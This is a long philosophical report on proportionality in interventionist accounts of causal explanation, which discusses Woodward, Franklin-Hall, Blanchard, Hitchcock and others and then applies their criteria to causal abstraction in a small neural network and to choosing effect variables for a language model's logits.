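Events with more than one sufficient cause require a further adjustment. Suppose a measure passes if at least one of two people votes for it, and both do. Changing either vote alone would not have defeated the measure. Interventionists usually still count each vote as a cause, because it would have made a difference if the other person had voted against. Blanchard argues that his comparison still holds after this adjustment. If the pigeon saw a red target and was also tickled, the target's colour would have mattered had there been no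 tickle. We still cannot infer that the colour would have mattered from the claim about ANY.

Blanchard considers his defence compatible with Woodward's, but the two make different comparisons. Woodward compares ANY with a model that has several variables and finds that ANY omits dependences. Blanchard compares ANY directly with RED, as Franklin-Hall does, so he doesn't need to introduce the more complex explanations that she wanted to exclude. His defence needs two principles, whereas Woodward's relies on one principle and the criterion for distinct variables.

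### When the merged items cannot vary separately

Suppose a machine has a dial with four positions, so that on each trial it either shows the pigeon a red target, gives it food, tickles it or shows it a blue target. RED and TICKLE are still distinct by Woodward's criterion, because the machine's construction rather than logic keeps them from occurring together. But the dial's position is also a variable. If we use that variable, red targets, food and tickling are mutually exclusive values, and a variable that merges the three loses no information about whether the pigeon pecks. Blanchard's revised exhaustivity would even favour the merged variable over one whose only values are the red-target and blue-target positions.

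This seems right for someone who wants to know how the dial affects the pigeon. It also means that whether merging is acceptable can depend on whether we describe the dial or what happens to the pigeon, and the criterion for distinct variables does not determine which we should describe.

A harder case comes from a reviewer of Blanchard's paper. Bridges connect four islands, and we want to know why nobody can cross every bridge exactly once and return to the start. A theorem shows that this is impossible if any island has an odd number of bridges, and two of these islands do. "At least one island has an odd number" seems a good explanation, although it merges facts about all four islands. Blanchard replies that to explain this system fully, we should also say which islands have an odd number. But he concedes that we still need the merged claim, since removing a bridge from each of those two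 islands might give the other two an odd number.

The islands also show a gap in the idea of distinctness. Every bridge has two ends, so the number of odd islands is always even. Any two islands can have any combination of odd and even, so each pair passes Woodward's test. Yet whether any three islands are odd or even determines whether the fourth is, and nobody can change one island from odd to even without changing another. We therefore cannot ask what would have happened if only one island had changed, which is the question Blanchard's specificity principle depends on.

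Distinctness alone cannot rule out merging either. The kinetic energies of gas molecules can vary independently, yet temperature merges them all, and temperature is one of Woodward's main examples of a good coarse variable. The difference may be that a blindfold can disable one cause of pecking without affecting the others, while ordinary changes to a gas do not disable only some molecules' contributions to the pressure. Woodward says he offers no general account of when variables may be merged.

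### One pecking or pecking in general

Franklin-Hall's argument concerns a single event, whereas Woodward answers it mainly for general causal claims. The effect of tickling is part of explaining what makes this pigeon peck in general. But Woodward thinks it is arguably irrelevant to why the pigeon pecked just now, if only the red target caused that peck. A longer list of possible causes therefore improves the general explanation but not the explanation of the single event.

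Blanchard goes further and accepts disjunctive answers to general questions. He thinks it is perfectly appropriate to explain why pigeons peck by saying "because they have learned to peck at certain things, or someone tickled them, or …". Woodward would accept the list too, provided it names separate causes.

Explanations of single events raise a related problem, even without the word "or". *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes Lucy dropping a rock and destroying a sandcastle. Another object with enough momentum would also have destroyed it, but "some object's momentum" is hardly a better explanation than "Lucy's dropping that rock". The more general explanation also leaves out Lucy, whom we may want to hold responsible.

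Blanchard discusses a similar worry about the pigeon. A red tile and a red shirt are different objects, so "a red stimulus" might seem to merge distinct causes. He answers that the phrase refers to the particular object the pigeon saw and describes it as red. The same answer works for Lucy's rock if we keep the rock fixed and generalise only about its momentum.

Revised exhaustivity does not answer the objection when the specific causes exclude each other. Suppose Socrates's cup can hold only one of hemlock, another deadly poison or water. "Poison" then covers an alternative that a variable with the values hemlock and water leaves out, so revised exhaustivity favours "poison". But "he drank hemlock" seems at least as good an explanation of his death. Under (P*), a variable for what is in the cup, together with a statement of which contents are deadly, does just as well as "poison", so Woodward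 can keep the hemlock explanation.

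## Whether a coarser variable is ever better

According to the argument about disjunctive causes, Woodward's requirement favours explanations that are too coarse. Franklin-Hall, and Weslake (2010) in *Explanatory Depth*, make the opposite charge against interventionism, that without practical limits it would always favour the most detailed explanation.

Weslake and Franklin-Hall both imagine people who have a complete fundamental physics and can calculate anything they like. By the interventionist standard, an explanation is better if it answers more what-if questions about the effect. Weslake reasons that if the world is entirely physical, every such question corresponds to a question about physical variables, so the fundamental explanation can answer them all. Franklin-Hall calls high-level explanations "uniformly impoverished" by this standard. In one of her examples, a car speeds up when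 the driver presses the accelerator. A brief explanation cites only the pedal, while a longer one describes the engine's parts and how they are connected. The longer one answers every question the brief one does, and also questions about what would have happened if the connection between pedal and engine had broken.

The charge matters because many philosophers, including Weslake himself, think high-level explanations are sometimes better, not just more convenient. Franklin-Hall describes an account of why they are better as a kind of "Holy Grail" that nobody has found. If interventionists cannot provide one, they seem to imply that economists cite interest rates only because an explanation in terms of physics would be too difficult to give.

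### No worse, rather than better

Woodward claims that a coarse explanation is no worse than a detailed one when the finer detail is conditionally irrelevant, meaning that the detail makes no further difference once the coarse variables have their values. He does not try to show that the coarse explanation is better. He intends his claim to hold even if someone could write out the detailed explanation in full. Rare exceptional states aside, a molecular explanation of a gas's pressure is therefore no better than one that cites its volume, temperature and number of molecules.

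The coarse explanation can answer some what-if questions about individual molecules, even though it does not mention them. If two molecules of the same mass had swapped velocities, the average kinetic energy would have been unchanged, so the coarse explanation implies that the pressure would have been the same. This example therefore does not show that the molecular explanation answers more what-if questions about the pressure.

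In the earlier equation $f(y) = g(p(y))$, $g$ describes how the effect depends on the coarse variable, and $p$ describes how that variable depends on the fine-grained state. Someone who knows both can answer every question that someone who knows $f$ can. The tie therefore depends on knowing $p$ as well as $g$, because $g$ alone doesn't determine which coarse value a given arrangement of molecules has.

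Woodward's answer does not cover the car. If the driver presses the pedal equally hard but the connection has broken, the car does not speed up. The state of the connection still matters once we know the pedal's position, so the longer explanation is better here. Woodward accepts such cases. He thinks it plausible that neurobiological variables affect many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are held fixed, and that an explanation with both kinds of variables would then be better than a purely psychological one. He rejects only the claim that finer detail always answers more questions about the effect.

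### Leaving out the explanations nobody can give

Woodward also restricts his answer to explanations that someone can exhibit, which excludes explaining the stock market by particle physics. Exhibiting an explanation is hard even within physics. Woodward points out that physicists can use quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the quarks and gluons that make up protons and neutrons, to calculate how protons interact at very short distances, but their usual method of successive approximation fails at longer ones. They need other theories to explain the properties of a heavy nucleus. A finer theory may answer questions about one set of effects while a coarser theory answers questions about another, and neither set of answers includes the other.

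This part of the answer changes the question, since Weslake and Franklin-Hall had explicitly set aside the limits on what people can calculate. Woodward admits as much. He would rather ask what features of the world, and what conception of explanation, allow people with limited abilities to explain things at a high level. He gives two reasons for declining the original question:

- *There is nothing to check the intuitions against.* He has no strong intuition about whether economics would explain a financial market better than an imaginary derivation from particle physics, and no scientific practice could show whether such an intuition was right.
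- *The argument would prove too much.* Scientists prefer theories that predict well and have few adjustable parameters. Perhaps an unlimited physicist's theory of the stock market would do better on both counts. Nobody would conclude that these are bad standards for comparing the theories people have.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Few people believe that economics would predict better than a complete physics used by a physicist without limitations, but Weslake does believe that a high-level explanation could still be deeper. Anyone who agrees with him will find fault with a standard of explanation that rules this out, but will have no similar objection to a standard of prediction. Woodward's reply is therefore persuasive mainly to people who, like him, have no firm view about the imaginary case.

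Limits on calculation also cannot by themselves explain why coarse explanations succeed. They give us a reason to want a simple explanation, but one is available only if a few variables summarise the detail. The claim that everything follows from the microphysics does not settle whether they do.

### Where the detail stops

Critics also worry that if more answers always make an explanation better, we have no way to decide when to stop adding detail. Woodward thinks the choice of explanandum largely determines when to stop. For example, physicists use Coulomb's law to explain the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The field around any real wire also depends on other charges nearby and on irregularities in the metal, so explaining it exactly could require an endless list of small influences. Physicists avoid this by explaining only the part of the field that comes from the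 charge on the wire, because they can reproduce that part with other wires.

A researcher who asks what affected American pupils' performance in a particular year might include the pupils' backgrounds, teacher training and funding. She can stop adding variables when her data no longer show that another variable's coefficient differs from zero. Woodward adds that if someone did want to explain every detail of one wire's field, it isn't obvious that a theory of explanation should rule out adding more and more detail.

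Woodward earlier used proportionality to choose between high-level explanations, for example when deciding whether to explain behaviour by how often neurons fire or by the detailed timing of their firing. He did not design it mainly for comparing such explanations with fundamental physics. It could guide the choice between them even if a complete physics would explain behaviour better than either.

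### Weslake's alternative

Weslake argues that a coarse explanation might be strictly better than a detailed one because it applies to some physically impossible but metaphysically possible systems that the detailed one does not. For example, he holds that the ideal gas law would be true in a world whose molecules obeyed Newtonian mechanics, as well as in our quantum-mechanical world. A quantum-mechanical explanation of a gas's pressure would fail in the Newtonian world. On his view, the gas law gives the deeper explanation because it is more abstract in this sense.

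Woodward replies that such worlds seem irrelevant. The gas law would also cover a world in which tiny men push molecules around to make them conform to it, but that hardly improves the law's explanation of the air in a tyre. Similarly, the possibility of silicon beings that behave exactly as ordinary psychology predicts would not make psychology a deeper explanation of human behaviour.

Woodward thinks conditional irrelevance captures what is right in the example. Any microscopic theory with certain general features leads to the gas law, and both quantum mechanics and some roughly Newtonian models have these features. Given those features, the other details of quantum mechanics make no difference to whether the gas law holds. The Newtonian models are informative because they share these features with the actual laws. This interpretation fits the example well, but it does not support the ranking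 that Weslake wanted, since it implies only that the gas law leaves out nothing relevant to the pressure.

### The picture and the hook

Hitchcock's example in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* avoids the dispute about imaginary physics, because anyone can state both explanations. A hook can hold 20 pounds. Someone hangs a picture on it that weighs 32 pounds, and the picture falls. Yablo's idea suggests that the cause was the picture's weighing more than 20 pounds, since the exact weight is too specific. Hitchcock instead gives an explanation in three parts:

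- The weight W is 32.
- Whether the picture falls, F, is given by F = g(W), where g(W) is 1 for weights above 20 pounds and 0 otherwise.
- Therefore F = 1, which means that the picture falls.

The exact weight, like COLOUR, leaves nothing out once its function, g, is stated. A different hook requires a different function but not a different description of the picture. Hitchcock thinks that Yablo's condition, and almost every later version of it, rests on an unspoken assumption that rules out dividing the information between a variable and a function in this way.

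Hitchcock then compares W with W*, a variable that has one value for weights above 20 pounds and another for the rest. Both satisfy Woodward's requirement equally well, but Hitchcock prefers W. He considers W* ad hoc, because its only purpose is to be proportional to this picture's fall. The owner may also want to know what it will cost to ship the picture, whether he can lift it and whether a hook that holds 40 pounds would be worth buying. He can answer all these questions using W and a suitable function for each effect. He cannot even use W* to work out whether the stronger hook would hold, since "more than 20 pounds" includes both 32 and 45. Without W, he would need a separate weight variable for every effect. Hitchcock credits Vera Hoffmann-Kolss (2014) with a similar point.

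Woodward agrees with nearly all of this. He adds that if he can lift at most 50 pounds, a model that covers both falling and lifting may need the weight to the nearest pound, even though the fall alone requires less precision. He does not conclude that proportionality is misguided, because some groups of effects all require the same level of detail. In his example, scientists can explain the values of temperature, pressure and volume in terms of one another without describing the molecules. He therefore suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables.

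This revision is substantive. For a single effect, one can always make a coarse variable proportional by drawing its boundary wherever the effect changes, as W* does at 20 pounds, but it is much harder to construct a family of variables that account for one another. The revision still gives no reason, however, to prefer temperature to a complete molecular description that someone has actually produced.

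Other interventionists have judged the same kind of case differently. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, consider an explanation of why some water is frozen. It cites a temperature of −17.3 degrees Celsius and a generalisation that maps every exact temperature to frozen or not frozen. They say this cause is not proportional but "below zero" would be. They cite Woodward's 2010 version of the requirement, which bans redundancy and so counts against the exact temperature. The two explanations tie under (P*), so the disagreement with Hitchcock comes from the choice of requirement.

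### Can merging states add information?

Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, reach Woodward's "no worse" conclusion by calculation, and then use it against proportionality. They distinguish two measures, both of which run from 0 to 1:

- *Specificity* is the share of the uncertainty about an effect that disappears, on average, when someone learns which value an intervention gave the cause.
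- *Proportionality* is how nearly the values of the cause and the effect match one to one. They base this measure on Woodward's 2010 version.

If several values of a cause have the same effect, proportionality falls but specificity does not.

In their main step, they consider a coarse variable whose value depends entirely on a finer one, as temperature depends on the motion of the molecules. Any influence the coarse variable has on the effect must come through the finer variable. Merging fine-grained states can discard information about the effect but cannot create any, so the coarse variable is never more specific than the fine one. The two are equally specific when the discarded detail is conditionally irrelevant.

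In one of their examples, four equally common brain states give a later mental state probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. An earlier mental variable has one value for the first two brain states and another for the last two, so its values give average probabilities of 0.65 and 0.2. The table compares the mental variable with the brain state and applies the same measures to the pigeon, assuming that the ten colours are equally likely.

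| Cause and effect | Specificity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Mental variable, later mental state | 0.158 | 0.085 |
| Brain state, later mental state | 0.195 | 0.069 |
| RED, PECK | 1 | 1 |
| COLOUR, PECK | 1 | 0.29 |

The mental variable is more proportional than the brain state, but it is worse for predicting what follows because it does not distinguish 0.5 from 0.8. RED and COLOUR predict the pecking equally well, although RED is far more proportional. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that specificity measures how well a cause lets us answer what-if questions, and that proportionality is irrelevant to whether high-level explanations can compete with lower-level ones. They think Woodward abandoned proportionality when he dropped the ban on redundancy, though he still uses the term.

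They are right that (P*) gives no credit for matching values one to one. Whether to call what remains "proportionality" is mostly a question of wording. Woodward's requirement is also still useful alongside a specificity score, because that score, like any based on mutual information, depends on which possibilities are chosen beforehand.

The pigeon example, in which the coarser description was supposed to be better, does not conflict with this result, because neither case shows that a coarse variable is better than a finer one that covers every colour. SCARLET is not a finer version of RED, since a target that is not scarlet may or may not be red, and V leaves out most colours.

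Exact ties may also be rare outside simple examples. Suppose two brain states realise the same mental state, but one gives an effect a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.69. The mental variable is then slightly less specific than the neural one. Gebharter and Eronen expect such differences to be very common in the brain, where many causes interact. Strictly speaking, these differences make the psychological explanation a little worse, and someone who still prefers it needs another reason, such as simplicity.

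### Other standards

Kinney (2019) rejects the general claim that more proportional causes give deeper explanations because of a related difficulty. In *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations*, he argues that the claim often fails when causes only change the probability of their effects, and he proposes a pragmatic measure of depth.

Stability can also favour a coarse description. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and Mary, who has it, goes bungee-jumping. Blanchard and colleagues think "the gene causes risk-taking" explains more than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", because the latter holds only for people who can afford the sport and live near a place that offers it. But this example describes the *effect* more coarsely, whereas proportionality compares causes of a fixed effect. Their example for causes is cholesterol, where,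 like Dong, they favour the finer description over total cholesterol.

*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* traces the preference for high-level explanations to a general preference for informative, logically strong beliefs, and denies that omitting detail is itself a virtue. The general preference sometimes favours the lower level instead, and the pigeon example shows how it can favour either. "Red targets cause pecking" is stronger than "scarlet targets cause pecking" because it covers more targets, but "the target was scarlet" is stronger than "the target was red". An explanation like Hitchcock's has both strengths, since it combines the exact value with a function that covers every value. If informativeness is the standard, his explanation of the picture's fall is better than the one that uses W*.

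### What people prefer

People may nonetheless prefer the coarser variable when two explanations tie. In *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), Kinney and Lombrozo propose that people trade informativeness against compression, or drawing fewer distinctions. How much information a person should give up depends on how useful that information is for the decisions she faces. If compression loses no useful information, the theory predicts that people will choose the most compressed model available.

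An example of the trade-off is the pigeon that pecks ten times at two shades of red, nine times at the other two shades, and never at the remaining six colours. If all ten colours are equally likely, specifying the exact colour takes 3.32 bits on average. A variable with three values, one for each number of pecks, takes only 1.37 bits and keeps all the information about the pecking. RED takes 0.97 bits, but it loses the difference between nine and ten pecks, which amounts to 0.4 bits. RED is therefore enough to predict whether the pigeon will peck at all, but not exactly how many times.

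Kinney and Lombrozo's *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression* reports two experiments in which people evaluated more and less compressed causal claims. The evaluations were sensitive to how much information would be lost by choosing the more compressed claim. Kinney and Lombrozo's *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation* (2023) reports three further studies, in which a total of 1,391 participants chose between causal models. Participants preferred the more compressed model when everything else was equal, and they also tolerated some loss of information.

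The preference for compression is a tie-breaker that (P*) lacks, so (P*) alone does not fully describe how people choose, but this does not show that the compressed model explains better. People have limited memory and attention, and a simpler model is easier to remember and use whether or not it is a better explanation. Weslake and Franklin-Hall asked what would be better for someone without such limits, and experiments cannot test this directly because every participant has them. People's tolerance for lost information shows even more clearly that preferring an explanation is different from its being better. If whatever people chose were the better explanation, then leaving out a real dependence would sometimes improve an explanation, rather than being a loss people accept for simplicity.

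The grain of a claim can also communicate what the speaker cares about. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, compare the claim that living in a neighbourhood with many families with children increases bicycle purchases to the same claim about an *affluent* neighbourhood of this kind. The two claims may differ not only in what they suggest about who buys bicycles, but also in how much importance the speaker seems to give to wealth. A speaker could therefore have a good reason to mention or omit affluence that is unrelated to how completely her claim represents what bicycle purchases depend on.

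## A small neural network worked through

Woodward's requirement is easiest to apply when we know exactly what the effect depends on, as we do for a neural network small enough to calculate by hand. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network whose four inputs form two pairs. Let each input be 0 or 1, and call a pair matched if its two inputs are equal. The network's output indicates whether the pairs agree, meaning that both are matched or both are mismatched. For example, the pairs in 0, 1, 1, 0 agree because neither is matched, while those in 0, 0, 0, 1 disagree because only the first is matched. Psychologists use such tasks to test for abstract thought. People and chimpanzees succeed at them, but pigeons so far have not.

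### From inputs to output

Between its inputs and its output the network has two rows of four units, each of which computes one number. Units 1 and 2, in the first row, compare the inputs of the first pair:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

Unit 1 is active, or above zero, only if the first input is larger, and unit 2 only if the second is. Their sum, P, is therefore the size of the difference between the two inputs. Units 3 and 4 do the same for the second pair, and their sum is Q. The second row computes P − Q and Q − P, replacing negative results with zero, and also passes on P and Q themselves. The output is

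$$y = \max\big(0,\ |P - Q| - 0.99\,(P + Q)\big).$$

The network reports agreement if $y \le 0$ and disagreement otherwise. Since y is never negative, agreement means that y is exactly zero.

| First pair | Second pair | P | Q | y | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Matched | 0 | 0 | 0 | agree |
| Mismatched | Matched | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | disagree |
| Matched | Mismatched | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | disagree |
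| Mismatched | Mismatched | 1 | 1 | max(0, −1.98) = 0 | agree |

The minus sign before 0.99 is essential. If it were a plus, two mismatched pairs would give y = 1.98, and the network would wrongly classify them as disagreeing. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, describes a larger version of the network, and its formula has the minus sign.

With inputs of 0 and 1, the network could do without the subtracted term, because |P − Q| is already zero when the pairs agree. The larger version needs the term because its inputs are shapes, each represented by two numbers, and some shapes differ more than others. The square and the triangle differ by about 1.62, and the pentagon and the triangle by about 1.30. Both pairs are mismatched, but |P − Q| is 0.31 rather than zero. Subtracting 0.99 times the sum of the differences brings the output to zero.

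### Causal abstraction

A much simpler causal model, a circuit with three gates, produces the same outputs. Each gate returns 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they are not. $B_1$ compares the first pair, $B_2$ compares the second pair, and $C$ compares the outputs of $B_1$ and $B_2$.

The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that it correctly predicts both the network's ordinary outputs and the results of interventions on the network. These predictions require a mapping between the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard map units 1 and 2 to $B_1$, which is 1 when their activations are equal. They map units 3 and 4 to $B_2$ in the same way, and the output y to C, which is 1 when $y \le 0$. The second row of units corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

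Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair is matched and the second is not, so y = 0.01, which indicates disagreement. We then carry out an interchange intervention, replacing the activations of units 1 and 2 with those they have on the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0. Unit 1 becomes active, P and Q are both 1, and y falls to 0. In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets $B_1$ to 0. Because $B_2$ is also 0, C becomes 1, and both models now indicate agreement.

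For a causal abstraction, this correspondence has to hold for every intervention i that the translation covers:

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network and $\mathcal{H}$ is the circuit. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the circuit, and $\omega$ translates interventions. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state, or we can translate the intervention, apply it to the circuit and run the circuit. The equation requires both procedures to produce the same circuit state.

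Checking it could take a long time, because the larger network has 81 possible inputs and so 531,441 ways to choose one input to run and two others to supply the activations for the two pairs. Geiger and colleagues check theirs with a computer program. For the small network, the four rows of the table are enough, because y depends only on P and Q, and any interchange intervention on either pair leaves P and Q each at 0 or 1.

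*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the pigeon in the same terms. A model with the values red and blue abstracts from one with the values crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, because changing red to blue has the same effect as changing crimson to cyan. *Causal Abstraction* distinguishes merging a variable's values, as in this example, from dropping variables and from grouping several into one. The circuit involves all three. It drops the second row, groups units 1 and 2, and then merges the group's activations into "equal" and "unequal". Geiger and colleagues connect the merging of values with Yablo's and Woodward's ideas about proportionality.

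They do not use Woodward's requirement to rank rival variables for the network. The following comparison with his cases is original to this report.

### Four variables for the first pair

Let the explanandum be whether the network reports agreement, and suppose the second pair is matched, so that units 3 and 4 are at zero. Inputs of 0 and 1 can put units 1 and 2 into three states. They are (0,0) when the pair is matched, (1,0) when only the first input is 1, and (0,1) when only the second is. There is a what-if question about each state, and four cause variables compete to answer them:

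- UNIT 1 records only whether unit 1 is active.
- PARTIAL has just two values, the states (0,0) and (1,0).
- MATCHED records whether the pair is matched.
- PAIR records both activations exactly, and comes with a function from each state to the network's report.

| State of units 1 and 2 | UNIT 1 | PARTIAL | MATCHED | PAIR with its function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | – | agree | agree | agree |
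| (1,0) | disagree | disagree | disagree | disagree |
| (0,1) | – | – | disagree | disagree |
| **Questions answered** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **3** |

All four variables satisfy (M*), since changing the state from (1,0) to (0,0) changes the report. UNIT 1 resembles SCARLET. Its value "active" always leads to disagreement, but "inactive" covers both (0,0), which leads to agreement, and (0,1), which does not. PARTIAL resembles Franklin-Hall's variable with the values scarlet and cyan, because it is correct for the two states it covers but omits the third. MATCHED resembles RED and PAIR resembles COLOUR, so these two tie under (P*) but not under the 2010 version.

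If the second pair is mismatched, the scores are the same but every report is reversed. MATCHED is therefore a good variable for the first pair's contribution, but a full explanation also needs a variable for the second pair.

Causal abstraction also rules out the two poor variables. If we replaced $B_1$ with UNIT 1, the circuit would have to give a single output for "inactive", which would be wrong for one of the two states. PARTIAL has no value when the inputs are 0 and 1, so we could not translate that state of the network into a state of the circuit. But abstraction does not favour MATCHED over PAIR. If we replaced $B_1$ with PAIR and gave C a suitable rule, the circuit would predict the results of the same interventions equally well. Like conditional irrelevance, abstraction establishes that the coarser variable is no worse.

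The comparison with SCARLET is inexact because nothing can be both scarlet and crimson, whereas an experimenter can set units 1 and 2 to any combination of values. By Woodward's test the units are distinct variables, so one could also say that UNIT 1 is a good variable and that the explanation lacks an arrow from unit 2. But if we consider only the states that inputs produce, the units are never active together, and they behave like exclusive values of one variable. On either view, the explanation omits what unit 2 does.

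### The value of y

MATCHED is adequate because the explanandum is a yes-or-no report. Suppose we want to explain the value of y instead, and we allow inputs other than 0 and 1. With the inputs 5, 0, 0, 0, units 1 and 2 are in the state (5,0), and

$$y = 5 - 0.99 \times 5 = 0.05.$$

The state (1,0) gives 0.01. Both values are above zero, so the network reports disagreement each time. Knowing that the first pair is mismatched is therefore enough to predict the report but not the value of y, so MATCHED omits a dependence when y is the explanandum.

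While the second pair is matched, y is always 0.01 × P, so P captures everything relevant and we don't have to go all the way back to PAIR. The state (0,5) also gives 0.05, and which of the two units is active still makes no difference.

Larger inputs can also make MATCHED inadequate for the report itself. Suppose the second pair is mismatched, with Q = 1. If P is 5, then y is 0, and the network correctly reports agreement. But if P is 300, then

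$$y = 299 - 0.99 \times 301 = 1.01,$$

and the network reports disagreement although both pairs are mismatched. The error appears whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. With inputs of 0 and 1 it never appears.

### A state that no input produces

No input can put units 1 and 2 into the state (1,1), because the first input would have to be both larger and smaller than the second. An experimenter can still produce this state by running the network on the inputs 0, 1, 0, 0, which activate unit 2, and replacing only unit 1's activation with the one it has on the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0.

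The two activations are now equal, so by the translation the first pair counts as matched, and the circuit predicts agreement. But P is 2 and Q is 0, so

$$y = 2 - 0.99 \times 2 = 0.02,$$

and the network reports disagreement. The states (0,0) and (1,1) both count as matched and lead to different reports. If we include (1,1), conditional irrelevance fails.

Geiger, Harding and Icard limit the kind of abstraction they use here to interventions "constrained by what actually happens in the model on the input space". An interchange intervention that copies both units from the same input meets this condition, but one that copies only one unit may not. The finer detail is therefore irrelevant only for the states that inputs produce.

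In this case, a different coarse variable removes the problem. If we count the pair as matched only when both activations are zero, rather than whenever they are equal, then (1,1) counts as mismatched and the circuit correctly predicts disagreement. The two definitions differ only on (1,1), which ordinary inputs never produce, so running the network on those inputs can't give us a reason to choose between them.

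Whether (1,1) is a relevant possibility depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know why the network gives its reports on actual inputs can reasonably ignore it, but a researcher who plans to intervene on single units can't, because her experiments may produce it.

### Merging the two pairs

We could simplify further by merging MATCHED and its counterpart for the second pair into one variable, AGREE, which is true exactly when the pairs are both matched or both mismatched. AGREE fits the network's output perfectly because it is the effect renamed. Like the variable that merges red targets with tickling, it loses information about causes that can vary separately.

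Suppose an experimenter disables units 3 and 4 by holding them at zero.

| P | Q | AGREE | Normal report | Report with units 3 and 4 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | true | agree | agree |
| 1 | 1 | true | agree | disagree |
| 1 | 0 | false | disagree | disagree |
| 0 | 1 | false | disagree | agree |

The value of AGREE alone doesn't predict the result, because each value leads to agreement in one row and disagreement in another. Separate variables for the two pairs predict all four rows, because the intervention makes the second pair count as matched and leaves the first unchanged.

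A second circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard makes the loss clearer. One of its gates computes whether all four inputs agree in the required way, and the output copies that gate. Another gate computes whether the first pair is matched, but nothing depends on it. Both circuits give the same report for every input, and AGREE explains both equally well. But changing $B_1$ changes the first circuit's report, while changing the corresponding gate in the second circuit does not affect the report. We therefore cannot tell from an explanation that cites only AGREE whether a system compares the pairs separately.

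Even this difference disappears if we allow a broader range of interventions. In the second circuit, we can imitate setting the first pair to "matched" by holding its idle gate at 1 and rewiring the other gate to ignore the first two inputs. If such operations count as interventions, the first circuit is an abstraction of a redescribed version of the second. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, but deny that every implementation of this sort explains much.

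### When training sets the weights

The small network has hand-chosen weights that give each pair its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) examines a three-layer network that learned the same task, with each object represented by a random list of numbers. In such a network, no group of hidden units corresponds to $B_1$, because training spreads information about both pairs across the same units.

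The circuit is nevertheless an abstraction of the trained network once a rotation replaces the individual activations with weighted sums of them. In the new coordinates, one set of numbers encodes the first pair, and researchers can intervene on those numbers without disturbing the rest. Some redescription of the network is therefore legitimate and even necessary.

Allowing every redescription would be too permissive. Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a network that performs a task implements every algorithm for that task if the redescription can be arbitrarily complicated. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss this proof and suggest judging a redescription partly by whether it helps to predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a network has a variable for whether two objects are the same, that variable should also take the right value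 for a pair of objects the network has never seen.

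## Choosing variables to explain a language model's logits

In the small network, MATCHED was enough to explain the yes-or-no report but not the value of y. A language model raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Its "output" could mean the whole list of logits, the probabilities, the difference between two logits, or just the token with the highest score. We have to choose one of these before we can use (P*) to rank activations as causes.

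A search found no author who uses Woodward's requirement to choose variables for explaining logits, so this application is original to this report.

### Four possible effects

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "the", and assigns them logits of 5, 3 and 0. One intervention on its activations changes the logits to 6, 4 and 0, and another changes them to 6, 4 and 1.

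| Effect variable | Before | After one intervention | After the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three logits | 5, 3, 0 | 6, 4, 0 | 6, 4, 1 |
| Probabilities | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 | 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 | 0.876, 0.118, 0.006 |
| "Paris" minus "Rome" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Top token | Paris | Paris | Paris |

The change to (6, 4, 1) adds 1 to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The activations behind this change are needed to explain the logits but not the probabilities. The change to (6, 4, 0) barely affects the probability of "Paris", but it reduces the already small probability of "the" by nearly two thirds. Neither change affects the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", or which token ranks first.

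The logits determine the probabilities, and the probabilities determine the difference between any two logits, since

$$z_i - z_j = \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

The probabilities also determine the top token, so a cause variable that omits nothing about the probabilities also omits nothing about the last two effects in the table. Those two effects do not determine each other. If the logits were 5, 3 and 9, the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" would still be 2, but the top token would be "the".

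### Which effect researchers measure

Most advice favours the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures, but they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. One of their examples is the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose some part of the model raises the logit of every name by the same amount. This helps explain why "Mary" has a high logit, but not why "Mary" scores higher than "John".

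Their other main reason is that a model's components contribute to its logits roughly by addition. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the logits are roughly weighted sums of the numbers in the final total. One component can therefore add 2 to a logit difference whatever the other components contribute, but how much this changes a probability depends on the difference beforehand. With only two tokens, raising the difference from −1 to 1 takes the probability of the token the component favours from 27 to 73 per cent, while raising it from 4 to 6 takes that probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent.

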